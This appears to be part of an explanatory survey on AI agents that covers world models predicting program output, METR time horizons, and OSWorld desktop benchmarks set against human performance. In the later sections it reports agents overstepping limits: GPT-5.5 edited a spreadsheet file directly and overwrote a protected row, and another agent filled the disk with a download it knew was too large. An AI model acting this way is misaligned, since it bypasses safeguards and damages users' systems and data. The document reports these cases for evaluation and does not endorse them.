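An agent that writes machine-learning programs can't test every idea, because each test means training a model. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-4B, to predict what such a program will print. Qwen receives the code, the installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit, and predicts any error message, the training log and the final score. The training set contained 497,056 programs that agents had already run, more than half of which crashed.

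On 1,700 new programs, the trained model's predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time. The best general model tested, a version of DeepSeek V4, matched 41.1% of the time. Copying the output of the most similar training program would have been right 28% of the time, so the trained model was doing more than recalling past results. It predicted every syntax error, since those are visible in the code, and did worst on programs that ran out of time.

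These programs all came from 17 tasks that also appeared in training. On three new tasks, MLE-World's accuracy fell to 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek. Much of MLE-World's skill therefore comes from half a million earlier runs on the same problems.

Ko and colleagues then gave the predictions to an agent that had 12 hours per attempt. At each step the agent drafted four programs, used the predictions to choose or combine them, and ran one. On average the agent beat 45.4% of the human competitors on each task's leaderboard without the world model, and between 47.1% and 52.1% with it, depending on which of five ways of choosing it used. Only the largest of these gains was clearly bigger than statistical noise.

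Most of the improvement may have come from avoiding complete failures. Without the world model, 84% of attempts ended in a valid submission, compared with 90% to 100% with it. If attempts without a valid submission count as zero, the average for valid submissions was about 54% without the world model and between 47% and 53% with it. This comparison is rough because the additional valid submissions may have been on harder tasks, but it gives no evidence that the best solutions got better.

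A more controlled experiment ran the agent from the same 150 half-finished attempts with and without predicted output. With predicted output, the average share of competitors beaten rose for all three methods tested, in the best case from 14.0% to 20.6%.

The model also outputs a confidence level for each prediction. In another version, the agent ran a program only when confidence was low or when the predicted score would be a new record. This reduced real running time by 30% to 40%, with results about as good. The best version beat 55.4% of competitors with 5.7 hours of running time per attempt, compared with 9.9 hours for the agent without a world model.

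*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied actions that need even more computing time. The researchers collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which took about 65 hours of GPU time each on average. They asked Claude Opus 5, a closed model, to predict how much a proposed change would improve the result. When it could read records of earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings of the changes rose from 0.51 to 0.77.

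Better predictions led to better choices of which experiments to run. When the model had to pick 3 of 16 proposals to run, the loss from missing the best one was 58% smaller with the records. In a longer trial, an automated research process could run 24 experiments. The best improvement it found was 15.8% larger with records from the same setting, and 11.6% larger with records from other settings only. Since the number of experiments was fixed, the difference comes from choosing them better.

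Longer reasoning did not make up for a lack of records. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort improved it to 0.89. As with MLE-World, good prediction depended on a large store of earlier observations.

### Where prediction pays

Predictions are more useful when checking them takes longer. Suppose an agent can predict seven out of eight test results correctly, roughly what GPT-5.5 achieved on real test suites. If the tests take ten seconds, trusting the prediction isn't worth it, because it saves only ten seconds and is wrong one time in eight. If each test takes ten hours and the agent has four candidates to test, the same predictor can help it choose which to run first and save up to thirty hours. A wrong guess loses time, but the run will expose the mistake.

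An agent can't safely delete a customer's data or change a live database just to see what happens, because the action may be irreversible. It can often try the action on a copy first, which again means running it instead of predicting the result. But some systems can't be copied, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* lists irreversible operations and private company systems among the places where a simulator is most useful. The theorem doesn't cover irreversible actions, since it assumes that the agent can always get back to where it was.

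There is much less evidence about such actions than about slow ones. The closest evidence comes from the mock web shop, where simulating a purchase before making it helped GPT-4 Turbo a lot but GPT-5 hardly at all. None of the experiments tested agents on live software that they could damage.

For everyday programming, where tests are quick and mistakes are easy to undo, the evidence so far favours running the code over predicting what it will do. CWM's traces are the clearest case, and no experiment has yet shown an agent fixing more bugs because its own predictions improved. The argument for prediction is stronger when experiments are slow and there are many candidates, although the gains are moderate and the predictors needed large records of earlier runs. Even there, prediction helped decide which programs to run and did not replace running them. That role could grow because, as Wang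 and colleagues point out, agents can already propose experiments faster than anyone can run them.

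## Do agents outperform human programmers at using computers?

Whether an agent outperforms a person depends on the measure, the person and the interface. The agent may do better on speed, accuracy, cost or consistency and much worse on another of these. A student, a contractor new to a codebase and the engineer who wrote it set very different standards. Editing files from a command line is a different job from finding the right button on a screen, and an agent that can do both may avoid the one it is bad at. Almost all the agents in these comparisons run on closed frontier models.

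### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as its yardstick. Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then ran agents on the same tasks. In METR's original method, an agent's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person *t* hours has the form

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

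Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months. With a made-up steepness of *b* = 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete 90% of three-hour tasks, 80% of tasks just under seven hours, and 20% of 108-hour tasks. Someone who needs reliable work would therefore have to give the agent tasks much shorter than 27 hours.

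An agent may need far less than 27 hours for a task that takes a person 27 hours. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that the agent is less reliable than a person. METR's original study took its times mainly from people who succeeded, so the horizon doesn't show how many others would have failed. Kinniment and colleagues provide more informative evidence by comparing models with people directly. They found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

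The evidence on human performance gets weaker as the tasks get longer. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the human times for the longer tasks in the November update are estimates. Cost is a large part of the reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

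Contractors are also a weaker baseline than a program's long-time maintainers, who can often make a change in minutes that would take a newcomer a day. If Naur was right that programmers hold a theory of their program, then a newcomer's time partly measures how long it takes to build that theory, and an agent that beats newcomers might still be slower than the maintainer.

### Contest problems and staff work

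Agents have beaten some of the strongest human programmers in programming contests. At the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest, the top contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The format suits a model, though, because each problem comes with a complete specification, tests decide whether the solution is correct, and contestants don't have to understand an existing codebase.

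Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data centre.

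In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference may be the most damaging problem for an agent working alone, because revising a draft only helps if the agent can tell which version is better.

METR saw a similar pattern on tasks without checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues say models are improving at such hard-to-score tasks too.

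Paid professionals also still do better work than agents on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, but agents are improving quickly. The benchmark gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as what a professional delivered. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 41.3% for that model, up from 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

These findings are consistent with METR's coding results. METR's contractors and agents had the same instructions, and neither knew the project beforehand. By contrast, an Epoch employee knows what the organisation wants from a piece of work, much of which nobody has written down. Agents now seem to outperform many skilled programmers at well-specified programming, but not yet at deciding what is worth building or judging whether the result is good.

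### Two-minute tasks on a desktop

A computer-use agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The standard test is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a real desktop, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet. After each task, a program checks the machine's final state. The median task takes a person about two minutes.

OSWorld (Xie et al., 2024) measured human performance with computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before. The students completed 72.4% of the tasks, a figure now known as the human baseline, but an accountant who uses spreadsheets every day would surely do better than the students on the spreadsheet tasks.

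Agents passed the students by early March 2026 at the latest. GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, scored 75% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, according to Future Humanism (2026). This result alone is weak evidence, because the 2.6-point lead amounts to about ten tasks and the students had worked on the uncorrected version. Later results are stronger evidence. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without any special channel for running code, and the best agent overall at 90.2%.

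Faulty scoring probably affects these figures as well. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five computer-use benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, because the checker rejected a valid solution (10.7%) or the task itself was broken (4.7%). Such errors should lower human and agent scores alike, so they make it harder to judge how far an agent is from perfect than whether it has overtaken the students.

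Agents with high success rates can also take roundabout routes. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) recorded an efficient manual route for every OSWorld task and compared 16 agents with it. Even the best agent needed significantly more steps than a person, and the agents spent most of their time planning and reviewing their progress rather than clicking. Those agents are now old, but the OSWorld-Pro results below show that some newer ones still take long detours.

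### Workflows of an hour or more

Success on two-minute tasks is weak evidence that an agent can do a day's work at a computer. The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which maintains OSWorld, therefore worked with other groups to build a much harder successor, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). It has 108 workflows, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

In one workflow, the agent has to file an expenses claim in an old-fashioned web portal. It must follow the rules in a PDF, find receipts in an inbox and match them to charges in a bank account. The form requires employee details that appear only in an earlier claim. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and the agent has to notice this and ask the user, who is simulated by another language model.

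Each workflow has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent earns credit for those it passes. The full score is the share of workflows in which it passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is its average credit. At release in June 2026, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had a full score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% and 49.5%, and the open-weight models MiniMax M3 and Kimi 2.6 each had a full score of 4.6%.

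There is no matching human score. Two annotators worked through each workflow to check that it was possible, and the 1.6-hour figure comes from their times. People can evidently complete these workflows, but the annotators had training and were looking for flaws in the tasks. The share of workflows that a typical office worker would finish without a mistake is unknown and may be well below 100%.

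People were cheaper at that point. An attempt by Opus 4.8 cost about $72, so at a 20.6% success rate each completed workflow cost about $350. GPT-5.5 cost roughly $200 per completed workflow. A person paid $50 an hour would cost $80 for a workflow of median length. The agents' figures also leave out the time a person would spend identifying failed attempts.

Longer workflows were harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But some short workflows were hard too. The models in the analysis had an average partial score below 30% on 44% of the workflows that take a person less than half an hour. Judging by the published percentages, there may have been as few as nine such workflows, so the exact share means little. The researchers point to specific causes of difficulty, such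 as a pop-up that moves while the agent is deciding where to click. They conclude that time horizons measured on software tasks only partly carry over to general computer use.

### What the later scores count

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose quickly after its release, but reports often don't specify whether they use the full-completion score or the partial score. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts full completions. Companies tend to lead with the partial score, which is always at least as high.

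The tests also differ. According to Steel.dev, a website that tracks these results, an August release changed some tasks and their grading, OpenAI used only the workflows that run offline, and Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 result. Vellum, a software company, reproduces the full scores that Anthropic published for that model. The other sources in the table below are the leaderboard in *OSWorld 2.0* by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, and OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

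| Model | Full score (%) | Partial score (%) | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | *OSWorld 2.0*, June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4 | 68.3 | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3 | 77.7 | Snorkel AI, best entry on the board |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | Vellum, quoting Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6 | OpenAI, offline workflows |
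| GPT-6 Astra | – | 79.5 | Anthropic, version 2.1, offline workflows |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 89.3 | Anthropic, version 2.1, offline workflows |

The two entries for Claude Opus 5 both use its highest effort setting, but their full scores differ by 13 points. GPT-6 Astra's partial score is seven points higher in Anthropic's table than in OpenAI's, which covers an earlier version of the benchmark. These differences make comparisons between rows risky. Within Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by about ten points and the closed Gemini 4 Carbon by about eight.

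That table gives only partial scores, but one can roughly estimate the full score from them. Claude Opus 5 finished 44.3% of the workflows and averaged 77.7% overall, so it must have averaged about 60% on those it didn't finish. The same calculation gives 62% for Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.2 averaged between 60% and 70% on its unfinished workflows, it finished between 64% and 73% of them all. Even 64% would be three times the best result from June.

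Anthropic's table has no column for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Snorkel AI lists it at 47.5% on a different benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, nearly tied with Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. That benchmark also consists of long professional workflows, but only 34% of its public tasks have graphical software as their main tool, so it is a poorer guide to how well the models use a screen. Other kinds of office work remain difficult for agents. The best agent on Snorkel AI's site passes 15.8% of a set of 101 tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets.

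### Which steps go wrong

An agent that fails at the first click gets the same final score as one that forgets to save. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents at Nvidia on 305 tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. Human annotators spent over 5,000 hours labelling each step of recorded runs. The researchers used these labels to check GPT-5.6 Sol, the language model that then judged the agents.

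Claude Opus 4.8 completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of the tasks, the highest score of any model. Four other closed models scored within three percentage points of it. These differences mean little, because the judge disagreed with the annotators on about 6% of subgoals, and a typical task has nine subgoals. The best open-weight model, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, completed every feasible subgoal in 55.1% of the tasks.

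The table shows the percentage of each type of action that made progress on a subgoal. An action that makes no progress isn't always a mistake, since an agent may scroll down just to check something.

| Model | Type | Click | Drag or move | Keyboard | Scroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 92.5 | 74.3 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 86.3 | 41.0 | 89.2 | 84.1 |
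| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 86.9 | 66.5 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Open-weight | 82.7 | 51.6 | 79.3 | 70.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 41.9 | 38.7 | 54.8 | 48.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | Open-weight | 39.0 | 24.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 |

Dragging is the weakest skill for every model here. The weaker models also miss with ordinary clicks. MiniMax M3, for example, tried to close a window but clicked beside the button. Opus 4.8 improved so much over Opus 4.7 at dragging that Wang and colleagues suspect it was deliberately trained to drag. If they are right, developers can train models to point accurately, and poor pointing should not hold agents back for long.

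Agents also failed for reasons other than poor aim. Claude Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. Some subgoals were impossible, such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist. Opus 5 kept trying these for 9.5 steps on average, Claude Sonnet 5 for almost 40 and MiniMax M3 for over 80. When GPT-5.6 Sol acted as a judge, it labelled only 5.1% of cases as impossible at its highest reasoning setting and 9.7% with no reasoning, while the annotators labelled 15.3% that way. This looks like the same optimism models show when they expect tests to pass and commands to work.

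Some agents also did worse on unfamiliar systems. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next completed 66.7% of the tasks that test rarely used applications, but 32.9% of those run on uncommon versions of Linux with unusual desktops. Sonnet 5 fell from 82.1% to 60.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the unusual systems. The two groups contained different tasks, so part of the gap may reflect their difficulty. Still, several of these agents seem to depend on the layouts they trained on, whereas a person who knows how windows and menus work can usually manage on a new desktop.

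### Will the lead grow?

Speed is the simplest reason to expect agents to outperform humans. OpenAI simulated how long its models would take on OSWorld 2.0 and estimated about 40 minutes per workflow for GPT-6 Astra, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The human median is 1.6 hours. This comparison slightly favors the model, because its 40 minutes include workflows it didn't finish and OpenAI included only offline workflows.

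Agents can also work in parallel, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand helper agents. This should help most with work that divides into independent parts, such as fixing the same problem in a hundred files. It helps much less with an expenses claim, where the agent has to find the receipt before it can fill in the amount.

Automatic feedback may matter more than either in the long run. A developer can train a model on millions of programming problems if tests can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, and warns that it may not extend to other kinds of work. Desktop tasks vary in how easy they are to check. A program can easily check the final state of a spreadsheet, but not whether an email strikes the right tone.

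Agents can also replace clicks with scripts. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that operates applications with the mouse and keyboard but uses a shell on the same machine to inspect files and run code. Of the models analyzed in *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 devoted the largest share of its effort, 78%, to code, files and direct calls to services. Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between these and the screen.

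Scripts are fast, but they can bypass the safeguards built into an application. In a purchase-order workflow, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact by working through the screen, but missed one of the approvals. Scripting gives agents an advantage over people who can't program, but a human programmer would also write a script for some of these jobs, so an agent's advantage over a programmer is mostly speed.

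The weaknesses that *OSWorld 2.0* describes are harder to fix with speed. Agents did worst when they had to recover unstated information, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting sources or notice that something had changed. In the purchase-order workflow, a chat message changed a rule while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget. The agents treated such messages as irrelevant. They also spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

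Those findings come from models that newer ones far outperform, and it isn't clear how far they still hold. Full scores have at least doubled, which would hardly be possible if agents still lost track of most long workflows. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and forgot the original request, and that GPT-6 Astra does this less. In an experimental feature of OpenAI's coding tool, the model keeps notes when its context fills up and can search everything that came before, so it no longer depends on a single compressed summary.

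Judging open-ended work looks like the most persistent weakness. Only weeks ago, Epoch AI and METR found models furthest behind people at this, and it is the hardest skill to train because no program can mark the answer. A growing lead in programming could make the weakness matter more. If an agent can write ten versions of a tool in an hour, somebody still has to decide which to keep, and an agent that favours its own work is poorly suited to deciding.

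### Why a high score doesn't reveal a world model

An agent could reach any of these scores without predicting much. A computer-use agent normally gets a new screenshot after every step, so it can click, look and correct itself, as Brooks's robots did. A faster agent can check more often in the same time, so it may beat a person by checking more rather than by understanding more.

Two agents can also get similar scores with very different numbers of steps. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 76.4% of the tasks in an average of 109 steps, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.8% in an average of 53. GPT-5.6 Sol may have needed fewer steps because it has better foresight, or only because it puts more actions into each step or checks its work less.

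Low scores are just as ambiguous. Missing a button by a few pixels has little to do with an agent's model of the computer. The moving pop-up is more interesting because clicking its button takes a small prediction. A person follows the movement and aims ahead, but the agent saw only still images and clicked where the last one had shown the button, which had since moved.

Sometimes an agent has the information it needs to predict the result of an action and still acts badly. One agent in the *OSWorld 2.0* study noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, then filled the disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing task. It may not have worked out what the download would do, or it may have known and put finishing the task first. The outcome is the same either way, so distinguishing these explanations would require questioning the agent before the download or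 probing its activations.

The ARC-AGI-3 games come closer to testing for a world model, because they penalise experimenting. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the same table. But Rodionov's agents completed every level of the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort settings, so the harness seems to make a large difference. A model that writes down a theory of the rules, or writes a program to simulate them, may be relying on that text or code rather than on anything in its activations.

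Less obvious evidence comes from the two ways the XLANG Lab ran its agents. In one setting, the model took one action at a time. In the other, it could send a batch of actions before seeing the result, so it had to choose the later ones without knowing what the earlier ones had done.

| Model | Actions sent | Turns per workflow | Actions per turn | Full score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One at a time | 190.5 | 1.0 | 18.5 |
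| Claude Opus 4.8 | In batches | 103.0 | 4.7 | 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One at a time | 318.4 | 1.0 | 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In batches | 160.7 | 3.7 | 18.2 |

Seeing the screen about half as often didn't hurt either model's scores. Batching actions should have lowered the scores if the agents had needed a fresh screenshot to choose each action, so they must have anticipated at least the routine effects of their actions, for example that clicking on a field and typing would fill it in. That is a modest kind of prediction, and the models decided when to batch, so they could do it only when the effects were easy to predict. Batching also let them fit more actions into the 500-turn limit. A stricter experiment would withhold screenshots at random moments, including just after an action with an unusual effect, and measure how much the scores fall.
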